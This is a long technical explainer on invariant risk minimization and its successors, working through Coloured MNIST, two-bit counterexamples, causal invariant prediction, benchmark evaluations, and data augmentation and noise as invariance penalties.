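Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the constraints with a penalty for how far w is from the best classifier in each environment. The obvious measure is the squared distance between the two, but it can become very large when Φ shrinks a feature close to zero. Suppose Φ passes on X₁ and c × X₂, and w uses only the first feature. In the first environment, the distance is zero when c = 0, which is the right answer. When c = 0.001, the best classifier undoes the shrinking by giving the second feature a weight of 909, so the squared distance is about 826,000. It is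 only 1.65 when c = 1 and 0.83 when c = 10, so training to lower this penalty would push c away from zero.

They used the slope of the error instead. If w is the best classifier for an environment, changing it slightly doesn't lower the error there, so the derivative of Rᵉ with respect to w is zero. This measure changes smoothly with Φ, but it can shrink without any prediction changing. Dividing the features by 10 and multiplying w by 10 makes the squared derivative a hundred times smaller.

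Fixing w closes the loophole. For linear models, the researchers proved that a single multiplier fixed at 1 is enough to test for invariance. Φ then makes the whole prediction, and training minimises

Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ × (d/dw Rᵉ(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ].

This version is IRMv1. The multiplier never changes and is there only so that training can take a derivative with respect to it. A positive derivative in an environment means the model's outputs are too large there, and a negative one means they are too small.

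If the loss is half the squared error, the derivative at w = 1 is E[Φ²] − E[ΦY]. Take the predictor 0.97 × X₂, which is close to the best single weight for the pooled data:

- With σ² = 10, the derivative is 0.97² × 21 − 0.97 × 20 ≈ 0.36.
- With σ² = 20, it is 0.97² × 41 − 0.97 × 40 ≈ −0.22.

The weight is slightly too large for the first environment and slightly too small for the second. For X₁, the derivatives are 10 − 10 = 0 and 20 − 20 = 0.

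The penalty on the X₂ predictor is about 0.18λ, the sum of the two squares. Its losses in the two environments add up to 0.97, compared with 15 for X₁. X₁ therefore has the lower total only if λ is above about 79. With a weaker penalty, training would still favour the blood test.

We can also find every linear predictor that escapes the penalty. For aX₁ + bX₂, the derivative is

σ²(a² + 2ab + 2b² − a − 2b) + b².

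If this is zero for both σ² = 10 and σ² = 20, then b² must be zero, which leaves a² = a. The only solutions are X₁ and the predictor that always predicts zero, which has twice the loss. With only one environment, the solutions form an ellipse that includes the regression on X₂. Adding the second environment rules out the effect in this example.

Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020) solve the two-level problem without this penalty in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*. They give each environment its own classifier and predict with the average of them all. Training adjusts each classifier in turn to lower the error in its own environment. They proved that, under mild conditions, the averages at which no single adjustment helps are exactly the invariant predictors. In their experiments, accuracy was similar to IRM's or better and varied much less between runs.

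### Red and green digits

To test IRMv1 on a neural network, Arjovsky and colleagues made a version of MNIST with a planted shortcut. Coloured MNIST has two classes, and they built it in three steps:

1. They gave the digits 0–4 the label 0 and the digits 5–9 the label 1.
2. They flipped each label with a probability of 25%, whatever the digit looked like.
3. They coloured the image red if the resulting label was 1 and green if it was 0, but swapped the colour with a probability of 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment.

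Because some labels are flipped, even a perfect reading of the digit predicts the label only 75% of the time. Colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, so the best guess in training is to follow the colour when it disagrees with the digit. If no labels were flipped, the digit would predict them perfectly and ERM would favour it. The flipped labels leave the wrong rule fitting the training data better, as the asthma pattern did.

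In the test environment, colour matches the label only 10% of the time. The table gives accuracies in percent, with standard deviations over ten runs.

| Model | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 ± 0.2 | 17.1 ± 0.6 |
| IRM | 70.8 ± 0.9 | 66.9 ± 2.5 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5 ± 0.2 | 73.0 ± 0.4 |
| Best possible invariant model | 75 | 75 |

ERM's test accuracy was far below the 50% that guessing would give. Its training accuracy was slightly above the 85% that colour alone gives on average over the two environments. Using the digit as well as the colour can't raise that figure, so the network had probably also memorised some of the noisy labels.

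The IRM network could learn that colour was irrelevant without any instruction to ignore it, because colour predicts the label differently in the two training environments. A red image has the label 1 about 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, while an image of a digit from 5 to 9 has that label 75% of the time in both. A network that relies on colour must therefore be overconfident in the first environment or underconfident in the second, and the penalty detects this.

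The network still used colour a little. Its accuracy fell by four points between training and test, compared with half a point for the greyscale model. Arjovsky and colleagues plotted how often the label was 1 for each value of the network's output. The curves for the three environments were closer together than with ERM, but separated at extreme outputs. The researchers suspect that too few images had such outputs for training to detect the difference.

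A designer who knew that colour was irrelevant would do better to remove it, as the greyscale model shows. IRM is meant for cases where the designer doesn't know this. But that designer has to accept a loss of 17 points on data like the training data, with no colour-reversed test set to show that the loss was worth it.

### Causes as invariant predictors

IRM develops an idea from causal statistics. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, started from a known property of causes. If a model predicts Y from all of its direct causes, the relation still holds when someone interferes with any variable except Y itself. Changing the dose of poison or breaking the testing machine doesn't alter how a given dose damages the organ. The researchers used this property in reverse, to search for causes. Their method, invariant causal prediction, works as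 follows:

1. Take every subset of the inputs, including the empty one.
2. Regress Y on the subset, and test whether the weights and the leftover errors are the same in every environment. If they differ, reject the subset.
3. Report only the inputs that belong to every remaining subset.

The last step makes the method conservative. If each test rejects a valid subset at most 5% of the time, the true set of causes passes its test at least 95% of the time. Whenever it passes, the method reports only true causes, so the chance of reporting a false cause is at most 5%. With a single environment, the empty subset passes because there is no other environment to compare against, so the method reports no causes.

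A small change to the poison example shows how the method works. The noise in Y keeps a variance of 10, and only the variance of the doses changes, from 10 in one environment to 20 in the other. The empty subset fails because the variance of Y rises from 20 to 30. X₂ by itself fails because its weight changes from 20/21 to 30/31. X₁ by itself passes, and X₁ and X₂ together also pass. Their weights are 1/11 and 10/11 in both environments, because changing the doses doesn't affect how the blood test responds to damage. The method reports X₁, the only input in both passing subsets.

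IRM would get this case wrong. The predictor that uses both inputs is invariant across these two environments, and its error is 0.91 instead of 10, so IRM prefers it. That predictor would then fail when the machine breaks. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on the theory of deep learning, describes the general problem that a spurious feature can also look invariant if the environments do not vary the right things.

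In the original example, IRM has the advantage instead. The noise in Y also changes between environments, so the variance left after regressing on X₁ rises from 10 to 20. Invariant causal prediction therefore rejects every subset of variables and identifies no causes. IRM succeeds because it requires only the best prediction to stay the same, not the size of the errors.

Peters and colleagues tested their method on yeast, using the activity of 6,170 genes in 160 ordinary samples and 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. The ordinary samples were one environment and the altered strains the other. When the method indicated that one gene affected another, the researchers checked this against a strain lacking the first gene, which they had left out of the analysis. Six of its eight findings (75%) were correct, compared with 9.2% of random guesses and at most two out of eight findings from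 the rival methods. Eight findings is a small sample, and the result depended on the settings, since only 9 out of 21 findings were correct when the researchers accepted models that fitted less well.

This approach doesn't carry over to images. The number of subsets doubles with each added input, and a single pixel is rarely a cause of anything. A fast general alternative to the search is also unlikely. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) proves that even with linear relations and two environments, deciding whether a non-trivial invariant solution exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. IRM avoids choosing subsets by learning a representation, but its objective can have several minima, so the result may depend on where training starts.

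Arjovsky and colleagues claim that the link to causation still holds after this change. Their claim covers every environment that someone could create by intervening on the system, provided that no variable ends up causing itself, the average of Y given its direct causes stays the same, and the variance of Y given those causes stays within a finite range. They state that a predictor is invariant across all these environments exactly when it uses only the direct causes of Y, and exactly when its worst error across them is as low as possible.

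An image can be seen as either the effect or the cause of its label. On one view, a writer has a digit in mind and the pixels are its effect, so a classifier predicts a cause from its effect. The IRM paper also gives the opposite view, that the picture causes the label, because most labels come from people who look at the picture. In that case the relation between picture and label is often stable, and ERM has a good chance of learning it. Invariance should help more when the label comes from somewhere else, such as a biopsy result that a model has to predict from an X-ray.

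### From a few environments to all of them

A designer never has all the possible environments. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that a limited number can be enough if the following assumptions hold:

- The target is Y = γ·Z₁ + ε, where Z₁ contains hidden core features, γ their weights, and ε noise that averages zero and is independent of Z₁.
- The input X is a linear mixture of Z₁ and other hidden features Z₂, and some linear operation can recover Z₁ from it. Z₂ may be correlated with both Z₁ and the noise.
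- Φ is linear and has rank r, meaning that it keeps r independent combinations of the d inputs.
- There are more than d − r + d/r training environments, and they differ enough from one another.

The exact form of "differ enough" is that, for every non-zero vector x, the vectors

E[XXᵀ]x − E[Xε],

one for each environment, span more than d − r dimensions. Two random halves of one dataset add nothing, because their averages are the same. If all the assumptions hold, a predictor that is invariant across the training environments is invariant across all the others too.

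For an image with 784 pixels and a representation of rank 10, the theorem requires at least 853 environments (784 − 10 + 784/10 = 852.4, rounded up). Coloured MNIST had two, and its network was not linear, so the theorem doesn't explain the success there. Arjovsky and colleagues tried to prove a non-linear version but could not.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* calls the theorem pessimistic, and the poison example supports this, since two environments were enough where the formula requires more than three. In simulations with ten causes, ten effects and three environments, IRM also recovered the true weights more accurately than ERM and invariant causal prediction in all eight set-ups, some of which had hidden variables influencing both the inputs and the target. The theorem would have required more than twelve environments for a representation of rank 10. A few environments can therefore be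 enough, but a designer has no general way to tell in advance when.

### Choosing the environments

The designer no longer has to name the shortcut, but does have to find batches in which it varies. Sometimes a single dataset can be split into such batches. Peters and colleagues did this with records of 4,739 American pupils to find out what influences whether someone gets a college degree. One environment contained the pupils who lived within ten miles of a four-year college, and the other contained the rest. Of the 13 recorded attributes, the two with a clear effect were the pupil's test score and whether the father had a degree.

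Such a split is safe only if it uses something that Y does not influence. Distance qualifies because it comes before the degree. In the poison example, splitting the patients into a batch with high blood tests and a batch with low ones would put most of those with unusually severe damage for their dose in the high batch. The relation between dose and damage would then differ between the batches, so the split would have destroyed the invariance that the learner is supposed to find.

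The range of environments the model will face also matters. In *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020) give a condition under which an invariant predictor has the lowest possible worst-case error. Each environment the model might face must have a modified version, also among those it might face, in which the rest of the input doesn't help predict the label once the invariant features are known. Their example is a photograph of a dog on grass. One could photograph the same dog in a studio, in the same light but in front of a green screen, so that the background gives no information about the animal.

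If the model will only be given images of animals in their natural habitats, the condition fails, because using the background always improves accuracy. If the possible environments include total darkness, even the animal's appearance is no longer an invariant feature. A designer who chooses the environments therefore also decides which changes the intended concept must hold under.

Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, compares this choice to a problem in the philosophy of science. Robert Nozick defined objective facts as those that stay the same under all admissible transformations, and held that we learn which transformations are admissible only through scientific investigation. Lopez-Paz, who helped develop IRM, agrees that no recipe exists for choosing environments and acknowledges that there was limited evidence that IRM outperformed ERM.

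## Two binary features: where the invariance penalty fails

The experiment depends only on which label a coloured digit's shape suggests and which label its colour suggests. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, therefore replaced each image with two bits. This model is small enough that they could calculate which predictor is optimal under each training objective, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation. Under those assumptions, any bad result comes from the objective itself.

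### Shape and colour as single bits

The label Y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The shape S equals Y, but its sign flips with a probability called the shape noise. The colour C is defined the same way, with a colour noise. Only the colour noise differs between environments. A model outputs a number f, and its loss is half the squared error, ½(f − Y)². The best output is therefore the average label, so an output of 0.5 corresponds to a 75% probability that Y = 1.

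The first case copies the original experiment, with shape noise of 0.25 and colour noise of 0.1 and 0.2 in training. When shape and colour disagree, ERM outputs 0.31 in favour of the colour, so its answer always follows the colour. In a test environment with colour noise of 0.9, it is wrong 90% of the time and has a loss of 0.985, about twice that of a model that always outputs zero. IRMv1 works in this case. With a penalty strong enough to enforce its condition exactly, it outputs 0.5 in favour of the shape whatever the colour, and its loss is 0.375 in every environment.

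In the second case, the shape noise is 0.1, and the colour noise is 0.2 in one training environment and 0.25 in the other. Shape is now more reliable than colour in both environments, which ought to make the problem easier. The table gives each predictor's loss. "Full IRM" is the original two-level problem, where the classifier can be any function of the features, and "practical IRM" is the version where it can only be a multiplier.

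| Predictor | Colour noise 0.2 | Colour noise 0.25 | Colour noise 0.9 (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Practical IRM | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Practical IRM does worse than ERM on the reversed environment, which is the kind of test IRM was designed for. They differ only in confidence, because the first three predictors all follow the shape when it conflicts with the colour, so each classifies 90% of cases correctly in every environment. But practical IRM relies more on colour. When each predictor is written as uS + vC, the colour weight v is 0.25 for ERM and 0.33 for practical IRM.

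### How the errors cancel

A predictor is invariant if, for each value it outputs, the average label is the same in every environment. IRMv1 checks only whether multiplying all the outputs by a common factor would lower the loss, which is a weaker test. The practical IRM predictor outputs 0.956 in the direction of the shape when shape and colour agree, and 0.294 in that direction when they disagree. The table compares these outputs with the average label, measured in the same direction.

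| | Colour noise 0.2 | Colour noise 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases where they agree | 74% | 70% |
| Average label when they agree (output 0.956) | 0.946 | 0.929 |
| Average label when they disagree (output 0.294) | 0.385 | 0.500 |
| Contribution of agreeing cases to the derivative | +0.0069 | +0.0182 |
| Contribution of disagreeing cases to the derivative | −0.0069 | −0.0182 |

The average labels differ between the environments, so this predictor is not invariant. It is slightly overconfident when the features agree and much too cautious when they disagree. A larger multiplier would help when they disagree and hurt by the same amount when they agree, so the derivative, and therefore the penalty, is zero in both environments. A classifier that could adjust each output separately would expose the problem.

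To see where this solution comes from, let s = 1 − 2 × (shape noise) and c = 1 − 2 × (colour noise). The derivative is zero when E[f²] = E[fY], which for uS + vC means

u² + v² + 2uvsc = us + vc.

This must hold for two different values of c. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves 2uvs = v, so either v = 0, as intended, or u = 1/(2s). With u = 1/(2s), the terms containing c cancel for every value of c, and what remains is

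v² = ½ − 1/(4s²).

With shape noise of 0.25, s is 0.5 and the right-hand side is negative, so no such solution exists. With shape noise of 0.1, s is 0.8 and v is 0.33 or −0.33. The extra solutions appear when the shape noise is below 0.146 or above 0.854. Léon Bottou, one of the researchers who proposed IRM, supplied this derivation after Kamath and colleagues had found the solutions numerically.

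Adding training environments doesn't remove the extra solutions, because they satisfy the equation at every level of colour noise. Practical IRM still yields the bad predictor when the colour noise in every training environment is below about 0.28. Strengthening the penalty then makes the predictor worse, because it steadily raises the colour weight from ERM's 0.25 towards 0.33.

Kamath and colleagues also trained neural networks on coloured digits with these noise levels, using 100 random settings. IRMv1 had a clearly lower test loss than ERM with the original noise levels and about the same loss with the new ones, so the networks did not reproduce the full disadvantage that IRMv1 has in the two-bit model. The disadvantage was more visible in a network that processed shape and colour separately, as the two-bit model does.

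### When full invariance is not enough

Full IRM can also select a poor predictor. Kamath and colleagues constructed two features that each take the values −1, 0 and 1, where the average label is always 0.3 times the feature's value. A predictor based on either one is therefore invariant. The first feature is zero, and so uninformative, a third of the time in every environment. The second is zero anywhere from almost never to almost always, depending on the environment. If the second feature is rarely zero in all the training environments, it has the lower training loss and IRM selects it. In the worst environment its loss approaches 0.5, the same as always outputting zero, while the first feature's loss stays at 0.47.

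Sampling noise causes a more practical difficulty. With shape noise of 0.25 in three environments, practical IRM finds the right predictor. When Kamath and colleagues changed the noise levels by at most 0.005, as a finite sample might, only the zero predictor satisfied the condition exactly. The change had little effect under a moderate penalty, but a strong one abruptly pushed the output to zero. The penalty therefore has to be strong enough to suppress the shortcut, but not so strong that chance differences between environments force the output to zero.

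### One more environment than changing features

The two-bit model has only one feature whose relation to the label changes. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) asked how many environments a learner needs when there are many such features. In their model, every environment has the same proportion of positive labels, and each feature is normally distributed given the label. The core features keep the same distribution in every environment, while the means and variance of the environment-dependent features can change. The learner has unlimited data, and its input is a mixture of all the features from which each can be recovered.

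Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that, when the mixture and the learned representation are both linear, IRM finds the best invariant predictor if and only if there are more environments than environment-dependent features. With 50 such features, it needs 51 environments. In the earlier theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues, the number of environments required grows with the size of the input instead.

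Suppose, for example, that features A and B both depend on the environment and have a variance of 1. For positive labels, their averages are 2 and 1 in the first environment and 1 and 3 in the second. For negative labels, the signs reverse. Neither feature is stable, but for positive labels 2A + B averages 5 in both environments (2 × 2 + 1 and 2 × 1 + 3). Its variance is also the same in both, so IRM would not reject it. A third environment where the averages are 1 and 1 would show that the combination is unstable, because it would then average 3.

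Each environment adds one equation that the weights of such a combination must satisfy. A solution generally exists as long as there are no more equations than features. The resulting combination adds information to the core features, so it predicts the training labels better than they do alone, and IRM selects it.

The two-bit model has one environment-dependent feature and two environments, which puts it above the threshold, but practical IRM still fails there. The theorem does not apply because it assumes normally distributed features, and the features in this model are binary.

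### Invariant only near the training data

For non-linear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that behaves well only where the training data lie. They drew a ball around the centre of each group of training examples in the space of environment-dependent features. The predictor uses only the core features inside the balls but all the features outside them, exactly as ERM would.

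When there are many environment-dependent features, almost no training example falls outside the balls. With 200 such features of variance 1, an example typically lies about 14 units from the centre of its group. If the balls have a radius of 20, then by the theorem's bound, at most one example in 70 billion falls outside. The penalty is therefore almost zero, and no realistic dataset could distinguish this predictor from the invariant one. But in a test environment far enough from the training environments, nearly every example falls outside the balls. If the correlations there are reversed strongly enough, and the features ERM relies on are reasonably predictive in every training environment, the predictor can be wrong more than 97% of the time.

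The gradient penalty on the skin lesions had a similar weakness between training images. The theorem shows that a low IRM loss cannot guarantee good behaviour far from the training environments. It doesn't show that training a network would produce a predictor like this one, which has to switch rules at the edge of the data. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM does not fundamentally improve on ERM in this setting, since ERM already does reasonably well when the new environments resemble the old ones.

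### Benchmarks and well-tuned ERM

Domain generalisation means learning from several sources and predicting on a new one. Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, two of the four researchers who proposed IRM, built DomainBed, a common benchmark for this problem. Studies usually run it on five image collections, as *Preserving Domain Generalization in Fine-Tuning via Joint Parameter Selection* (2025) describes. Each collection has four or six domains, and one collection contains pictures from camera traps. Researchers train on all but one domain in a collection, test on the remaining one, and repeat until they have tested on every domain.

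Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that carefully tuned ERM matched or outperformed the prominent alternatives, a result that *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) credits with turning the field's attention to how methods are evaluated. The linear threshold makes the result less surprising, because training on three or five domains would be enough for at most two or four environment-dependent features, and photographs probably have many more. The domains are also divided by where the pictures came from, and a particular shortcut may not vary between those sources.

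### Choosing the settings without the test environment

Every method in this family has a penalty weight, and no one has a principled way to choose it. Choosing it on validation data from the training environments favours the shortcut, as happened with the gradient penalty on Decoy MNIST. Validation data from the test environment would solve this, but the method is meant to work without them.

Arjovsky and colleagues used the test environment to choose IRM's settings on Coloured MNIST. Kamath and colleagues report that Arjovsky's team tried random settings and kept the network whose lowest accuracy across the training and test environments was highest. The penalty's weight was 1 for the first 50 to 250 of the 501 training steps, then jumped to between 100 and 1,000,000. Arjovsky's team chose the settings for ERM arbitrarily, so the published comparison favoured IRM.

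IRM's advantage on the original digits did not depend entirely on this, because IRMv1 also beat ERM when Kamath and colleagues compared all the random settings. But the network with the best training objective, which a designer can compute, had a notably worse test loss than a model that always outputs zero.

Researchers disagree about whether a fair comparison can use data from the test domain to choose settings. *Moment Alignment* (2025) defends the practice on the grounds that few people would deploy a model without trying it on at least a small sample from its new domain. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, object that it gives over-optimistic results. Someone who has labelled data from the new domain could also train on them, so a method that needs them for tuning should be compared with methods that use them for training.

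Loss and accuracy can also rank models differently. Lopez-Paz cites 2026 work by Veličković and colleagues in which the model chosen for its higher likelihood could be the less accurate one out of distribution. In the two-bit model, all three trained predictors are equally accurate, but their losses on the reversed environment range from 0.18 to 0.38.

### Successors to IRM

The best-known successor is risk extrapolation (REx), which Krueger and colleagues proposed in 2020. One version, V-REx, minimises

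average of Rᵉ + β × variance of Rᵉ,

where Rᵉ is again the loss in environment e. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) gives an example of two rules that shows what this changes. One rule is wrong 30% of the time in every environment, while the other is never wrong in half of the environments and wrong 50% of the time in the rest. ERM prefers the second rule, whose average error is 25%. But its errors have a variance of 0.0625, so V-REx prefers the first rule once β exceeds 0.8.

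V-REx also fixes the failing two-bit case if β is large enough. The shape predictor has a loss of 0.18 in both environments. Among predictors of the form uS + vC, the only ones that use colour and have equal losses give the shape a weight of 1.25, and their loss is above 0.28. Forcing the losses to be equal therefore selects the shape predictor.

In the example with the poison and the blood test, however, equal losses are the wrong requirement. The error from predicting with the dose doubles in the second environment, where the damage is noisier, but the error from predicting with the blood test hardly changes. V-REx would therefore choose the blood test, which fails when the machine breaks, while IRM with a strong enough penalty chooses the dose. Whether the losses should be equal depends on whether the label is equally noisy in every environment, which the designer has to know. Rosenfeld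 and colleagues also showed that their negative theorems extend to variance penalties.

In 2021, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues proposed a different addition, an information bottleneck, which favours representations that keep little information about the input. It is meant for cases where the core features completely determine the label. If a digit's shape always determined its label, the average label for each combination of shape and colour would be the same in every environment. A representation that kept both would then count as invariant, and the classifier could still use colour. The bottleneck favours a representation that discards the colour.

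Kamath and colleagues report that Ahuja, Wang and colleagues argued, in a 2021 analysis of sample complexity, that IRM can have an advantage over ERM only when the inputs from different environments overlap substantially. The non-linear counterexample of Rosenfeld and colleagues depends on environments that barely overlap, which lets a predictor treat each one separately. A designer can check for overlap more easily than for most of the other conditions, at least when the inputs have few dimensions. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues also relaxed IRM's condition to hold only approximately, and bounded how many examples this version needs to come close to its result with unlimited data.

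### Which penalties remove a shortcut completely

In *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, Wang, He and Cui (2026) borrow a method from physics to predict what strengthening each penalty does. Landau's theory expands a magnet's energy in powers of its magnetisation to describe how the magnetisation disappears at a critical temperature. Similarly, Wang and colleagues expand the training objective in powers of the model's use of a feature.

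In their simplest model, a feature's effect on the output is the product of two weights, as in a small two-layer network. A penalty can grow with the square of these weights or with their fourth power. After training, the size of the feature's effect is

max(0, a − √(μ(μ + λ₂γ))) / (m + λ₄γ).

Here a is how strongly the feature correlates with the label, γ is how much the feature varies between environments, μ is the strength of the ordinary penalty on large weights, and m is the curvature of the loss. λ₂ and λ₄ are the strengths of the quadratic and fourth-order penalties. The table shows the effect of applying one of these two penalties at a time, for a = 0.5, μ = 0.1, m = 1 and γ = 1.

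| Strength of the penalty | Effect with the quadratic penalty | Effect with the fourth-order penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.004 |

The quadratic penalty eliminates the model's reliance on the shortcut at a strength of 2.4, while the fourth-order penalty only reduces it. V-REx is a fourth-order penalty, so some reliance remains at any finite strength. IRMv1 also starts with a fourth-order term, but its higher-order terms have mixed signs, so reliance may not fall steadily as the penalty grows and may drop sharply at large strengths. This fits the experience that IRM is hard to tune. Small networks, some of them trained on data built from MNIST, showed the predicted patterns, but at strengths that depended on the network.

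Most methods in the quadratic group make the features' distributions match across environments. They can also eliminate good features, such as the dose in the poison example. In the formula, a stable feature remains after the shortcut is eliminated only if it correlates more strongly with the label than the shortcut does or has a smaller γ. Wang and colleagues also found that stable features degraded earlier with 256 examples per environment than with 8,192, which they attribute to chance differences between small samples.

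The theory has two important limits. It describes models that barely use the shortcut, so it cannot rule out solutions far from these, such as the one in the two-bit model. And a designer generally cannot work out from a few training environments how sensitive the features truly are to the environment without further assumptions about what causes what.

### Hospital notes and planted words

Recent tests on text show that much depends on how the environments differ. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) used three tasks: judging whether book reviews are helpful, sorting news articles by topic, and telling thrillers from romances by their plots. They created shortcuts in three ways. In the first, they inserted a word that matched the label 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. In the second, the shortcut and the label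 shared a hidden cause. In the third, they selected examples so that a feature and the label coincided more often than usual.

When the shortcuts were reversed in the test data, IRM beat ERM in all nine combinations of task and shortcut, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. On data like the training data, it scored 2.2 to 11.7 points lower than ERM. The conditions suited IRM well, because each dataset had one planted shortcut and two environments that differed in its strength, and training adjusted only a linear layer on top of a fixed language model. Grunenwald and colleagues mention an earlier study on judging whether one sentence follows from another, in which IRM helped little when the environments were natural genres of text and more when researchers built them to differ in a known bias.

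Tan and colleagues tested a shortcut that arises when a dataset combines several sources. If one hospital contributes mostly notes about patients who abuse drugs, a classifier can learn to predict drug abuse from that hospital's abbreviations. In training, positive labels were four times as common in one source as in the other, and the test data reversed this ratio. The researchers tried 16 random settings for each method and chose among them by worst-group accuracy on validation data. The table gives worst-group accuracy (%) on the reversed test, averaged over five runs.

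| Training | Drug abuse in clinical notes | Death in hospital | Hate speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 83 | 37 | 51 | 57 |
| IRM | 85 | 40 | 51 | 59 |
| Repeating examples from rare combinations | 87 | 47 | 58 | 64 |
| Discarding examples from common combinations | 87 | 47 | 61 | 65 |

IRM's gains are no larger than the variation between runs. The methods in the last two rows use the same source labels as IRM, but only to balance the training data so that the source no longer predicts the label. Discarding data had the best average result of all 18 methods compared.

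IRM probably did worse partly because the proportion of positive labels differed between the sources. Suppose a phrase appears in 90% of notes about drug abuse and 10% of other notes at both hospitals. If 20% of one hospital's notes are about drug abuse, a note there with the phrase has a 69% chance of being about drug abuse. If the proportion at the other hospital is 80%, the chance is 97%. The phrase means the same thing in both places, but by IRM's definition it is not invariant. Grunenwald and colleagues kept the label proportions stable, and point out that IRM needs this when the label influences the text. Balancing the data removes the difference in proportions before training.

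Tan and colleagues also found that a model's worst-group accuracy on familiar data was a poor predictor of its accuracy after the reversal, which they could predict much better from the size of the shift. When they varied how strongly the source was correlated with the label in the test data, worst-group accuracy changed almost linearly, and a linear fit explained 86% to 97% of the variation on the three datasets. A designer who knows the sources can run this test before deployment by resampling existing data. A steep line shows that the model still depends on where a text came from.

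## Transformed images: data augmentation as a statement of what should not matter

Repeating or discarding examples can weaken a correlation only if the dataset already contains exceptions to it. With data augmentation, a designer makes the exceptions by altering existing examples. Someone who turns every training digit by a random angle and keeps the labels is claiming that the angle has no bearing on which digit it is. In general, the claim is that for every transformation t in a chosen set and every input x,

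correct label of t(x) = correct label of x.

A feature mask could not express this invariance, because rotating a digit changes pixels all over the image, and none of those pixels is irrelevant by itself.

### Copies, penalties and architecture

The usual way to enforce the claim is to add the altered copies to the training data and minimise the average of ℓ(f(t(x)), y). The model learns to label the copies correctly, but it need not treat them exactly like the originals. For example, it might give the correct digit a probability of 0.9 when the image is upright and 0.6 when it is turned. Lyle and colleagues showed in 2020 that augmentation does not guarantee invariance.

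A consistency penalty targets the disagreement itself. Training adds a term such as

λ(f(x) − f(t(x)))²,

which is 0.09λ in this example. The term contains no label, so it also works on unlabelled images. A model that gives every image the same output has no disagreement at all, so the penalty has to accompany the ordinary loss. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, describe a version called ReLIC, which penalises differences between the probabilities that a model assigns under two augmentations.

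The designer can also build the invariance into the model. If r is a quarter turn, the average

F(x) = ¼[f(x) + f(rx) + f(r²x) + f(r³x)]

is the same for an image and its quarter turns, because turning the image only reorders the sum. This holds for every image, including those unlike anything in training. It also holds if the claim is wrong, and no amount of labelled data can then correct the model. With copies or a penalty, the labels still have some influence.

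### Penalising change in a chosen direction

Simard, Victorri and colleagues (1992), in *Tangent Prop*, pointed out that an altered copy resembles its original so closely that a network learns little from it. They penalised the change in the output instead. If s(α, x) is the image x turned by a small angle α, the tangent vector

t = (s(α, x) − x)/α

lists how fast each pixel brightens or darkens as the turn begins. The output changes at the rate ∇ₓf(x)·t, and training adds the square of this rate to the loss.

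Suppose a model of a two-pixel image outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Moving brightness from the first pixel to the second has the tangent vector (−1, 1), so the output changes at the rate w₂ − w₁. Penalising this rate pushes the weights towards each other, but the model can still respond to the total brightness. A gradient penalty with a mask covering both pixels would push both weights to zero.

In a small test on a network with one input and 20 hidden units, Tangent Prop reached stable performance after 1,300 passes through the data, compared with 8,000 for training on altered copies. But its invariance is local, because the tangent vector describes only the start of a rotation.

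*Tangent distance*, a later account of this line of work, shows how much judgement goes into choosing transformations. It lists seven for digits: two shifts, rotation, scaling, two ways of shearing or squeezing, and thickening the lines. The researchers tried others with less success. They also had to blur the images to make the tangent vectors useful over longer distances, but too much blurring closed the lower loop of a 5, and the classifier labelled it a 6.

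This knowledge helped less when there was more training data. With 9,709 training digits, building the seven invariances into a classifier that copies the label of the most similar example lowered its error rate from 5.7% to 2.5%, the same rate that two people achieved. With 60,000 digits, the invariances lowered the error rate from 2.4% to 1.1%, but a large neural network without them did equally well.

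### Noise as a gradient penalty

Adding random noise to a feature amounts to claiming that small changes in it do not matter. *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) showed that training with a little noise on the inputs is equivalent to adding a penalty on the input gradient. Adding noise only to the masked features is therefore close to using the Decoy MNIST penalty.

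To see why, take the loss (f(x) − y)² and add independent noise εⱼ, with mean zero and variance s², to each masked feature j. If the noise is small,

f(x + ε) ≈ f(x) + Σⱼ gⱼεⱼ + ½ Σⱼ Σₖ Hⱼₖεⱼεₖ,

where gⱼ and Hⱼₖ are the first and second derivatives with respect to the masked features. Now subtract y, square the result and average over the noise. Each εⱼ averages to zero, as does the product of two different ones, while εⱼ² averages to s². Without the higher powers of s, the expected loss is

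(f(x) − y)² + s² Σⱼ gⱼ² + s²(f(x) − y) Σⱼ Hⱼⱼ.

The middle term is a masked gradient penalty of strength s². If the slope is 3 and s is 0.1, it adds 0.01 × 9 = 0.09 to the loss.

The last term depends on curvature and can be negative. Rifai, Glorot and colleagues (2011), in *Adding noise to the input of a model*, warn that it may encourage a sharply curved function if the predictions are too high or too low on average. Bishop argued that it drops out at the minimum, because a flexible network with enough data predicts the average label for each input, so f(x) − y averages to nearly zero. (His formula has half the curvature coefficient derived here, which does not affect the argument.)

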